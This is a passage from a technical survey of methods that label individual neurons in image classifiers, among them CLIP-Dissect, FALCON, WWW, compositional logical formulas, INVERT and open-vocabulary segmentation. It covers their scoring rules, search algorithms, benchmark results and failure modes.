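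A longer list is less likely to lack the right word, but it also contains more competing words. In *WWW*, Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024) reran CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of a ResNet-50. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the list, it gave the exact name for 93.3% of neurons. With about 80,000 nouns from WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet took its class names, it did so for only 45.6%. Some of the misses were harmless, since a synonym counts as an error, but the average similarity in meaning between the chosen and correct names also fell, from 0.84 to 0.68. This is probably because CLIP often can't distinguish the right noun from closely related ones, since chance matches can hardly explain such a large drop.

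WWW is also the name of the alternative that Ahn and colleagues propose. It takes a neuron's 40 top-activating images and gives each word the score

s(t) = average over the images of [cos(image, t) − cos(image, "a photo of")].

It then keeps every word whose score is at least 95% of the best word's score, so a neuron can have several labels. A second pass over cropped images, with a looser threshold of 90%, adds what the researchers call minor concepts.

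As the formula is written, subtracting the score for "a photo of" lowers every word's score equally, so it affects how many words pass the limit but not which word comes first. Suppose three words match the images at 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27. Without the subtraction, the limit is 0.285 and two words pass. If "a photo of" matches at 0.20, the scores become 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07, the limit becomes 0.095, and only the best word passes. In the researchers' tests, the subtraction raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and surplus words, from 0.34 to 0.42.

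With the 80,000 nouns, WWW's answers included the exact class name for 64.5% of neurons. Part of its lead over CLIP-Dissect may come from being allowed several answers, and its lead on F1 was smaller, at 0.42 against 0.36. On a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the choice of word list made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. CLIP-Dissect led with 72.3% to WWW's 66.0% when the list held only the class names, but with the nouns CLIP-Dissect fell to 10.4% and WWW to 14.2%.

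### Words from captions, minus those that also fit near misses

FALCON takes its words from captions instead of a prewritten list. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, 2023) designed it mainly for the neurons of a network's final representation, the list of numbers that the network passes on to the next task.

FALCON starts with the images that activate a neuron above a threshold. It crops each one to the region that matters to the neuron, which it finds with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to locate the parts of an image that contribute to an output. It then uses CLIP to search LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, for the five captions that best match each crop. It extracts the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions and drops uninformative words such as "photo"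 and "background".

A word's score is the average, over all crops, of the highest CLIP score among the captions that contain the word:

score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_w(q, p),

where n is the number of crops and C_w(q, p) is the CLIP score of caption p for crop q if the caption contains w, and 0 if it doesn't. If "shaggy" occurs in captions for three of four crops, with best scores of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28, its score is 0.90/4 = 0.225. A word has to recur across the crops to score well, so a single odd caption does little damage. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08.

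The highest-scoring words may describe something that the images share but that does not activate the neuron. To find such words, FALCON looks for images that resemble the strongly activating ones but activate this neuron less. The neuron's activation on these images must be below average, while the activations of all the other neurons, taken together, must be close to their average on the strongly activating images. FALCON extracts words from these images in the same way and deletes them from the neuron's description.

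One neuron in the study responds to komondors, large white dogs whose coats hang in cords. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The near misses were also pictures of white dogs, so FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" and kept the other four. For another neuron, the near misses were vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side".

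This comparison is more demanding than the penalty in CLIP-Dissect, which depends only on whether a word also fits other neurons. Near misses show that being a white dog is not enough to activate the komondor neuron. But the deleted words may still be true of everything that does activate it. Without "dog", a reader could take "shaggy, coat, corded" to describe a rug if the description didn't also include "komondor".

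Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowd workers which of the top six words fitted the strongly activating images and not the near misses. The workers accepted 84.2% of 600 words, and 94.6% of those that FALCON had ranked first. These figures cover only neurons with more than ten images above the activation threshold, which FALCON requires. Only about 20% of the neurons in the networks studied met that condition, and some of those still had no recognizable theme. Kopf and colleagues could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18.

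For neurons that have no clear description on their own, the researchers suggest describing groups of neurons instead. One neuron responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another responded to both rockets and morels. The images that strongly activated both neurons showed only the texture of morels. Images that activated the first neuron together with a third one showed coral reefs. A group can have a clear description even when its members don't, but that description doesn't apply to any single neuron.

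### Errors inherited from the matching model

CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and WWW choose labels based on how CLIP matches words to images, rather than on human annotations. If CLIP doesn't recognize a concept, adding words to the list won't help. Oikarinen and Weng expect this to cause problems with networks for specialized tasks, such as classifying astronomical images. For chest X-rays, Kalibhat and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with an image-text matching model trained on medical images and taking the words from radiology reports.

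CLIP also makes errors on ordinary photographs. Writing an object's name on a picture can make CLIP match the picture with that name, whatever else the picture shows. If a neuron's top-activating images contain a lot of text, the label may reflect the words in those images.

Image-text matching is most likely to mislabel neurons that respond to low-level features such as stripes, edges and colors. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" that probably responds to blue. It completely missed that a third neuron responds to white backgrounds. In an early layer of ResNet-50, it labelled several neurons "snorkeling". A captioning method described one of them as responding to green objects.

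The method's design explains these mistakes. CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map, which discards where the neuron was active. CLIP then scores the whole photograph, with no indication that only the stripes matter. CLIP was also trained on captions, and a caption for a picture of a zebra is likely to mention "zebra" but not "stripes". In late layers, many neurons respond to whole objects, so what CLIP names is more often what activates the neuron. The penalty can make these mistakes more likely in early layers, because "stripes" may fit several neurons there and "zebra" only one.

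Human ratings seem to contradict this. Two people looked at 50 random neurons per layer in two networks and judged whether each neuron's label matched the ten images that activated it most. They could answer yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0).

| Network | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on scenes | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
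| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The first layer got the highest ratings in both networks. Many neurons there respond to a plain color, and CLIP-Dissect often names colors correctly. But the question raters were asked also doesn't let them detect the typical error, a label that is too narrow. If the ten pictures they see all show zebras, the word "zebra" matches perfectly, even if the neuron would respond just as strongly to a striped shirt.

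A larger study with crowd workers found the same pattern across layers, with an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. Words drawn at random from the list were rated 2.61, so a rating in the middle of the scale is weak evidence that a label fits. Oikarinen and Weng also checked images beyond the most activating ones for some of the neurons with the best scores. The labels usually fit images from the top 0.1% of activations. Many images from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label, though color labels fit better than object labels.

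One remedy is to show CLIP only the part of the image that activates the neuron. FALCON does this approximately by cropping the image. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses the activation map to mask the rest of the image, which also works for regions that aren't rectangular. *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions* (Sannomiya and Hotta, 2025) uses regions found by Grad-CAM in WWW.

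Masking should help when the misleading object lies outside the active region, as when a neuron responds to the grass around a dog. It helps less with the zebra, because the visible stripes are still a zebra's. Replacing CLIP with a stronger matching model, which all of these methods allow, has the same limitation. If nearly every striped thing in the probing dataset is a zebra, "zebra" and "stripes" fit the neuron's activations equally well, and distinguishing them requires pictures of other striped things.

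## Joining concepts into logical formulas

If a neuron responds to both horses and dogs, the formula "horse OR dog" describes it correctly, while either word alone does not. Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced these descriptions, called compositional explanations, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their method keeps the human annotations and IoU score of Network Dissection, but it can join concepts from the list with AND, OR and NOT.

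### From masks to formulas

For every image, each concept has a mask that marks the pixels annotators labelled with it. The logical operators combine these masks pixel by pixel. "A OR B" marks the pixels with at least one of the two labels, "A AND B" marks those with both, and "A AND NOT B" marks those with A but not B. AND is useful because a pixel in Broden can have several labels.

The result is another mask, so IoU can score a formula the same way it scores a single concept. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels, with 90 on horses, 90 on dogs and 20 elsewhere. Horses and dogs cover 100 pixels each.

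| Formula | Active and described | Active or described | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 90 | 210 | 0.43 |
| dog | 90 | 210 | 0.43 |
| horse OR dog | 180 | 220 | 0.82 |

A formula's length is the number of concepts in it. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with length. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a rule for counting them. For the 1,198 concepts in their version of Broden, it yields about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Scoring all of them for every neuron is impractical, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which works as follows:

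1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these ten to every concept on the list with each operator, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The number of formulas kept at each step is the beam size.

### Formulas for a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas described the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. They used 1,105 concepts from the ADE20k part of Broden and, like Network Dissection, counted only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations as active.

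The average IoU rose by 68%, from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. For example, the best single label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12 and one of ten reached 0.17. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and it excludes football fields and railings. It shows that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, which "bullring" alone would not suggest. Even so, an IoU of 0.17 leaves most of the neuron's behavior unexplained. If the neuron and the formula covered equal areas, only 29% of each area would overlap.

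Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand.

| What the neuron responds to | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | various towers |
| One visual pattern in things with unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | – |

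"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" counts 88 of 128 neurons (69%) as having learned a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 40 (31%) as polysemantic. One neuron's formula is cradle OR bus OR fire escape. These objects share vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, so the formula looks like that of a polysemantic neuron, with three unrelated words joined by OR. Someone has to look at the images to tell the two cases apart.

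The researchers also measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each neuron, to test whether neurons with well-fitting formulas are associated with better classification. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU. The correlation was modest (0.31) and doesn't show that these neurons cause the higher accuracy. Photographs of clear, familiar objects may be easier both to classify and to match with a formula.

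The same analysis gave the opposite result for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was −0.60, because the neurons best described by formulas responded to shortcuts, such as the word "nobody". Mu and Andreas conclude that the relationship depends on which concepts are on the list.

### Editing photographs to test a formula

A formula also predicts how a neuron will respond to images outside the probing dataset. Mu and Andreas used these predictions to change the network's classifications. They looked for neurons that had a large weight towards a class but a formula that seemed wrong for that class, then edited a photograph by hand to activate or silence the neuron.

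One neuron that contributes strongly to "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Making the water in a swimming hole blue changed the prediction to "grotto". The same edit worked on several other networks trained on the same scenes, which suggests that water color correlates with the class in the training photographs. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though only in the network the formula came from.

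The researchers varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small. A similar edit that turned a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable.

These edits are better evidence for the formulas than a higher IoU, since the formulas correctly predicted what would happen on new images. But the paper presents chosen examples rather than a success rate over many neurons. An edit also affects more than one neuron, so a changed prediction doesn't prove that the intended neuron caused it. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

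### What beam search misses

Beam search can discard a concept that scores poorly alone but would be part of the best formula. Suppose a neuron is active only on pixels 1 and 2, and the list has three concepts.

| Formula | Pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.40 |
| C | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.40 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0.50 |
| A OR B | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.40 |
| B AND C | 1, 2 | 1.00 |

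With a beam size of one, the search keeps only A because it has the highest score. Every later formula must start with A, so the search never tries "B AND C", which fits perfectly. A beam size of two would find this formula because the search would also keep B or C. With a thousand concepts, though, even a beam of ten can miss both parts of the best formula. This is most likely when two broad concepts overlap in a small area that matches the neuron.

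La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. They start by rewriting the score:

IoU = active pixels that the formula covers / (all active pixels + inactive pixels that the formula covers)

They then split the covered pixels into those with one label and those with several. For pixels with one label, the count for a combined formula follows exactly from the counts for its parts. OR adds the two counts, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the first part's count. For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range. If one concept covers 30 of 50 such pixels and another covers 40 of them, at least 20 and at most 30 pixels have both labels.

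These ranges give an upper limit on the IoU of a formula and of every longer formula that starts with it. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels and the search has already found a formula with an IoU of 0.50. The concept "lamp" covers 5 of the active pixels, and no concept covers more than 20 of them. Adding two concepts to "lamp" can raise the overlap to at most 45 pixels, and the union is at least 100. No three-concept formula that starts with "lamp" can therefore have an IoU above 0.45, so the search can drop them all without scoring any.

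The algorithm continues with the candidate with the highest upper limit on IoU and drops any candidate whose upper limit is below another candidate's guaranteed minimum. To save time, it first calculates rough limits from totals over the whole dataset, then refines them image by image for the most promising candidates. In a test with Broden and a ResNet, it estimated limits for about 130 million candidates per neuron but calculated the exact IoU of only 47. This took 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than ordinary beam search, which scored about 54,000 formulas exactly.

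The guarantee applies only to formulas built by adding one concept at a time, up to a maximum length (three in these tests). It doesn't cover formulas such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". The search also becomes much slower for neurons that no formula fits well.

Having the optimal formulas let La Rosa and Gilpin check how often beam search, with a beam size of five, had missed them. The two IoU columns show averages over only the neurons for which the searches returned different formulas.

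| Network | Neurons with a non-optimal formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The percentages overstate how often beam search found a worse fit, because they include formulas that have the same IoU as the optimal one but connect the concepts differently. Without these, the percentages are about 7%, 23% and 28%. The gains in IoU are tiny. The average improvement over all the neurons in the ResNet layer would be only about 0.0004.

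Beam search is therefore good enough for measuring how well formulas fit a layer. It is less dependable for interpreting individual neurons, because in most cases where its formula differs from the optimal one, the two also contain different concepts. Even formulas with the same concepts can differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the optimal formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. Under the first formula, the neuron responds to sinks only if they are white, but under the second it responds to sinks of any color. The IoU difference of 0.004 is too small to give much confidence in either formula, and testing the neuron on photographs of colored sinks would be a better way to choose between them.

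### Exclusions that no image tests

Sometimes two formulas with different meanings have the same exact IoU. For another neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't support the formula's apparent claim that the neuron doesn't respond to them. The exclusion can be tested for flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

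The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers. La Rosa and Gilpin present this as a correction of beam search, and it is the more cautious formula. However, it marks exactly the same pixels in the dataset as the beam search formula, so the two have the same IoU. IoU is therefore no reason to prefer either one, and searching for the highest IoU doesn't generally prevent formulas from including untested exclusions.

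A simple check would be to count the images in which each excluded concept appears with each concept it is supposed to restrict. If the count is zero, the exclusion should be removed or marked as untested. If it is small, the exclusion may depend on a handful of photographs. The swimming-hole edit tests the exclusion more directly, because it puts water and blue in the same image and shows how the network responds.

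### Formulas for weaker activations

The formulas so far describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to weaker activations in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They sort a neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values. For each range, they count only the pixels with activations in that range as active and search for a formula of three concepts, so each neuron gets five formulas.

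Ordinary beam search took more than an hour per neuron for a single range. To make five searches practical, the researchers first estimated each formula's IoU from the size and position of the concepts in each image. They then calculated the exact IoU only for formulas that could still be among the best. This reduced exact calculations from about 39,700 to 129 per neuron and the time to less than two minutes, without changing which formula the search finds.

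The following results are for the last layer of a ResNet-18. A default formula is one that the search also returns when the activations have no pattern.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas for the lowest range have the highest IoU but are nearly useless as descriptions. Most are combinations of colors, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur for many neurons. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, found that every range received formulas of this kind, and concluded that they are defaults. These formulas have high IoU because weak activations and common colors both cover a large part of each image.

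An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the same search would score on random activations. A score of 0.27 can be meaningless in one range while 0.09 is informative in another. The range where default formulas are most common also depends on the network. In a DenseNet layer whose neurons can have negative activations, it was the middle range, at 95%, because values near zero fall there.

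Higher activation ranges often gave more specific formulas. For example, neuron 455 responds to streets, and its formulas describe increasingly specific street scenes as the activation rises. But for neuron 368, different ranges gave formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. They call their figure only an indication, since the judgment is subjective. Some of the difference was also inevitable, because a neuron counted as having one meaning only if the formulas for all its activation ranges were related. Still, the result means that a formula for the strongest activations shouldn't be read as a description of everything the neuron responds to.

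### Image labels instead of masks

All of these searches need datasets in which someone has outlined the concepts. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement with INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whole images, which are much easier to obtain. INVERT reduces each activation map to its average and uses AUC instead of IoU. The formula "dog OR llama" is true of an image if the image has either label, and the AUC measures how well the neuron's average activation separates those images from all the others.

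INVERT uses beam search much as Mu and Andreas do. It can describe any unit that yields one number per image, including the neurons of vision transformers. In a comparison of six methods, Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT, unlike CLIP-Dissect and FALCON, doesn't depend on a second neural network whose errors could enter the description.

For many of their experiments, Bykov and colleagues used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, adding 473 broader WordNet categories, such as "truck", to the 1,000 class labels. They tested INVERT on the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, because the correct class for each of these neurons is known. INVERT found it for 73.2% of the neurons in ResNet-18, 82.2% in GoogLeNet and 86.9% in DenseNet-161, while Network Dissection found it for only 19% to 20%. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because an output neuron has no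 activation map and the only available masks were rectangles around objects. In two networks whose outputs are maps, the methods were nearly equal, with 98.8% against 95.1% in one and 95.2% for both in the other.

Image labels also make it easier to add a missing concept. INVERT first labelled neuron 154 of a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, after the researchers added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. They added these images only because they already suspected that some neurons respond to Chinese watermarks. The neuron has one of the three largest weights towards the class "carton", so the network probably uses watermarks to help recognise cartons.

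AUC doesn't penalize descriptions for being too narrow, so when the search had no restrictions, the best description for most neurons was a single ImageNet class. INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For neuron 88 of ResNet-18, raising this minimum had the following effect.

| Formula | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
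| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Broader formulas have a lower AUC because they include vehicles that activate the neuron less. The data don't determine which row is the right description. The narrow formula is better for learning what activates the neuron most, and the broad one for learning what else might activate it. The user chooses between them by setting the minimum.

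INVERT also reports a significance test, the Mann–Whitney U test. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if images with and without the concept activated the neuron equally. In one example, a poor description of a transformer neuron failed the test with a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's descriptions all had p-values below 0.005.

Passing this test is a weak requirement. With 50,000 images, even a tiny difference can be significant, such as an AUC of 0.51 for a category of 5,000 images. The test also assumes that someone chose the description before looking at the data, whereas INVERT chooses the best of many. For a category of 50 images unrelated to the neuron, the AUC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04. The best of 1,000 such categories would reach about 0.63 by chance and easily pass. The test can reject a description that is no better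 than noise, but the AUC and the share of images covered are more useful for judging one that passes.

### Better fit or better explanation

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best achievable IoU as long as shorter ones remain available, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that longer formulas are better explanations. La Rosa and colleagues make the same point and compare descriptions on several other measures. These are their averages for single labels from Network Dissection and three-concept formulas from Mu and Andreas's method.

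| Measure | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active area that the description covers | 14% | 15% |
| Share of the described area where the neuron is active | 15% | 18% |
| Share of images matching the description in which the neuron responds to the described area | 58% | 53% |
| Similarity of the activations when the rest of the image is hidden | 0.62 | 0.57 |

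The IoU increases by more than half, but the other four measures change little compared with the variation between neurons, and two of them get worse. On these four measures, a typical three-concept formula is barely a better description than a single label.

Bykov and colleagues found something similar when they calculated the AUC of formulas chosen for their IoU. In the last block of a ResNet-18, lengthening the formulas from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.058 to 0.085 but lowered the average AUC from 0.837 to 0.818. The AUC also fell in one DenseNet layer and hardly changed in two other layers. If the longer formulas captured the neurons' behavior much better, both scores should have improved.

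Choosing formulas for their AUC causes the opposite problem. In the same ResNet block, INVERT's average AUC rose from 0.896 with one concept to 0.997 with two, but the average IoU of these formulas was only 0.002, probably because AND can single out a few images that happen to activate the neuron strongly. The minimum share of images is meant to prevent this.

Longer formulas also make neurons look more different. Of the single labels that Mu and Andreas found, only 42% belonged to just one neuron. That share rose to 97% for formulas with three concepts and 100% for formulas with ten. They interpret this as evidence that neurons are highly specialized. But with billions of formulas available, a small difference in activations is enough to change which formula a neuron gets. For example, three neurons got "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two got "sink OR toilet OR countertop", which is weak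 evidence that the two groups have different roles.

Chance matches are probably not the main problem. Yan and colleagues' bound on such matches implies that going from 1,000 candidates to 15 billion raises the margin of error for plain accuracy on 10,000 images only from 0.023 to 0.037. But the bound doesn't cover IoU, and the score for a rare concept may depend on very few images. A direct check would be to search for the formula on half of the images and score it on the other half, where concepts that fit only by chance would lose their advantage.

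That check would not catch stand-ins, because both halves come from the same collection. If a neuron responds to vertical rails, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" will fit both halves about equally well, but it will wrongly predict no response to a fence, which also has rails. Finding such errors requires images that show the suspected pattern but none of the formula's concepts.

A longer formula is most convincing when each added concept improves the fit substantially and the concepts together suggest something that new images can test. For neuron 106, expanding the formula from "bullring" to three concepts raised the IoU by about 0.035 per added concept, while the next seven raised it by only about 0.007 each. The first three concepts already suggest that the neuron responds to sports fields, and a few photographs of other kinds of sports field would test that idea better than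 adding another concept. Later studies usually limit formulas to three concepts, which also keeps them readable.

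## Formulas and weighted sums over concepts that a model detects

The formulas described so far can contain only concepts that people have annotated. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use a pretrained model to outline the concepts, then search for formulas much as before. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, also use a model to detect the concepts, but they combine them in a weighted sum instead of joining them with AND and OR.

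### Masks from lists of words

La Rosa and Gilpin's method starts with lists of words that the user writes, one for each level of detail. For a network that recognizes birds, one list might contain species and another might contain parts such as "bird's wing". CAT-Seg, a segmentation model built on CLIP, takes an image and one list and assigns each pixel the best-fitting word, which produces a mask for every word on the list. The method then divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and uses beam search to find a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

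The lists have to be separate because each pixel gets only one word per list. If "animal" and "cat" were on the same list, CAT-Seg would label each cat pixel with only one of them, and which one would depend on its training data. With separate lists, the same pixel can count as both "blue bird" and "bird's wing".

This rule also limits what a formula can express. Two words from the same list never share a pixel, so joining them with AND gives an empty mask, and "flower AND NOT car" marks the same pixels as "flower". A formula over a single list therefore only lists alternatives, and its exclusions add no information. La Rosa and Gilpin ignore exclusions when they compare formulas.

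CAT-Seg also has to assign a word to every pixel, so if the list has no word for something in the image, the model gives those pixels a wrong word and makes that word's mask inaccurate. Adding "background" and "other" to the list can help, depending on how the segmentation model was trained. But memory limits the length of the list, because the model must store a score for every word at every pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin would like to test the 10,000 most common English words but can't, whereas CLIP-Dissect handles 20,000 because it stores only one score per word for each image.

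### Human and model masks on the same images

To test whether the model's masks are good enough, La Rosa and Gilpin described the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. They used the ADE20k validation images and gave CAT-Seg the dataset's labels as the list of concepts to detect. They also tried Mask2Former, a segmentation model that detects only the concepts in COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. The table shows the average IoU of the formulas.

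| Activation range | Human masks | Mask2Former, fixed list | CAT-Seg, any list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

Replacing the human annotators with CAT-Seg hardly changed the scores, and in the highest range the average rose from 0.070 to 0.079. This rise doesn't show that the formulas became more accurate, because each set of formulas was scored against its own masks. For example, CAT-Seg often labels upright tanks as arcade machines. If a neuron responds to both, this mistake raises the IoU of "arcade machine", which would be lower with correct human masks. Scoring both sets of formulas against the human masks would be a fairer test.

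La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison with 50 neurons on six other sets of annotations. In the highest range, CAT-Seg's average IoU was within about 0.005 of the average from human annotations on five of the six sets. On Pascal VOC, it was 0.051, compared with 0.077 from human annotations. Pascal VOC has only 20 object classes, and its annotators left everything else unlabelled. CAT-Seg probably did worse because it had to fit most of each picture into those 20 classes.

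### Similar scores, different labels

Descriptions can differ even when their averages are similar. The formulas from human masks and those from CAT-Seg shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts, from the lowest activation range to the highest. The overlap was smallest for the strongest activations, where formulas are usually most informative.

Some of the disagreement is only about the level of detail. One neuron got the label "CD player" from the human masks and "video player" from CAT-Seg, probably for the same devices. La Rosa and Gilpin searched WordNet for a more general word that covered both labels, which resolved the difference for 4% of all concepts. Another 8% were pairs such as "mountain" and "hill", which appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant images.

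The remaining differences are harder to dismiss. For 17% of concepts, the two labels appeared together in more than half of the images, and for 19% they did so less often or never. With the 12% above, these shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of concepts that the formulas didn't share. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these cases to visual patterns that the list has no word for, so both methods have to choose a substitute. In that case, the human masks are no more correct than CAT-Seg's.

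Adding the pattern to the list may not help, because current segmentation models recognize patterns poorly. Their developers tune them with fixed phrases such as "a photo of a …", which suit objects better than stripes or grids. La Rosa and Gilpin tried other phrases, but both the masks and the formulas got worse.

### Neurons that recognize birds

The method is most useful when the relevant concepts have no human masks. La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, using CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They wrote seven lists of bird features, including species, colors, shapes and parts, and added the ADE20k labels as an eighth list. They had no human masks for the bird features, so they used ADE20k's images and masks for the version of the method that uses human masks. These are the results for the highest activation range.

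| Masks | Images | IoU | Share of the active area that the formula covers | Share of the described area where the neuron is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | ADE20k | 0.052 | 14% | 10% |
| Mask2Former | Birds | 0.029 | 67% | 3% |
| CAT-Seg | Birds | 0.077 | 19% | 13% |

The IoUs of 0.077 and 0.052 come from different images, so the difference between them is weaker evidence than the labels are. With ADE20k, the best-matching concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither appears in the bird classifier's training images. An IoU of 0.328 is high for a single neuron, but the "pool table" label doesn't help explain how this network recognizes birds. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also found dubious "pool table" labels with ADE20k.

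Mask2Former had the right images but only one relevant word, "bird". "Bird" covers most of the images that activate the neurons, but also many that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the same error with a neuron that responds only to pets. The label "animal" covers every image that activates it, but half the images that match the label don't activate it.

CAT-Seg's lead also depends on the lists, which La Rosa and Gilpin had refined for that model. Four other open-vocabulary segmentation models scored between 0.042 and 0.068 with the same lists. The search is also slow, taking four to five minutes per neuron, or about eight days for the whole layer on one workstation.

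### Ratings by 100 participants

La Rosa and Gilpin recruited 100 people to rate the descriptions and excluded three who had finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw images with the neuron's active regions uncovered. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they rated how many of the concepts in a formula appeared in those regions (alignment), how many had the right level of detail (precision) and how many helped with the network's task (relevance). These are the average ratings for the bird classifier.

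| Masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from ADE20k | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Mask2Former | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

CAT-Seg's large lead in relevance is partly due to its lists, most of which contained bird features, so even a wrong formula would often mention something that helps to identify birds. Alignment is a better measure of whether the description fits the neuron, and Mask2Former scored higher on it. But many of Mask2Former's formulas contained only the word "bird", which is easy to accept in a picture of a bird.

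The study was also small. It had 60 questions per network, each about a different neuron, divided among three methods and three kinds of rating, so each average in the table is based on about seven neurons. For the scene classifier, where human masks were available for the same images, CAT-Seg's formulas got the same alignment rating as the human version (3.53).

### Adding "shop window" to the list

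The user can also revise the lists after seeing the formulas. One neuron of the scene classifier had a formula made up of words for brand names. The formula's IoU was 0.093, and the neuron's active regions seemed to show shops and shop windows. La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts to the list and ran CAT-Seg again. The new formula included them and had a higher IoU.

They point out that the user changes only the list and can't force a word into the formula, because the search leaves out words that fit the neuron badly. However, the suggestion was based on the same images that produced the higher score, so photographs of other shops would be a better test. Adding a word can also change the masks of other words, because CAT-Seg may reassign pixels it had labeled with low confidence.

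Separate lists also let the user ask narrower questions about a neuron. For neuron 19 of the bird classifier, searching all the lists together gave the highest IoU. Searching only bird-level features or only parts gave lower scores, but showed which species, colors and body parts the neuron responds to. The combined formula leaves some of these out because it is limited to three concepts.

### A neuron as a weighted sum

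A formula divides activations into on and off, or into five ranges with a formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng instead predict the activation itself with a weighted sum, which they call a linear explanation:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + … + b.

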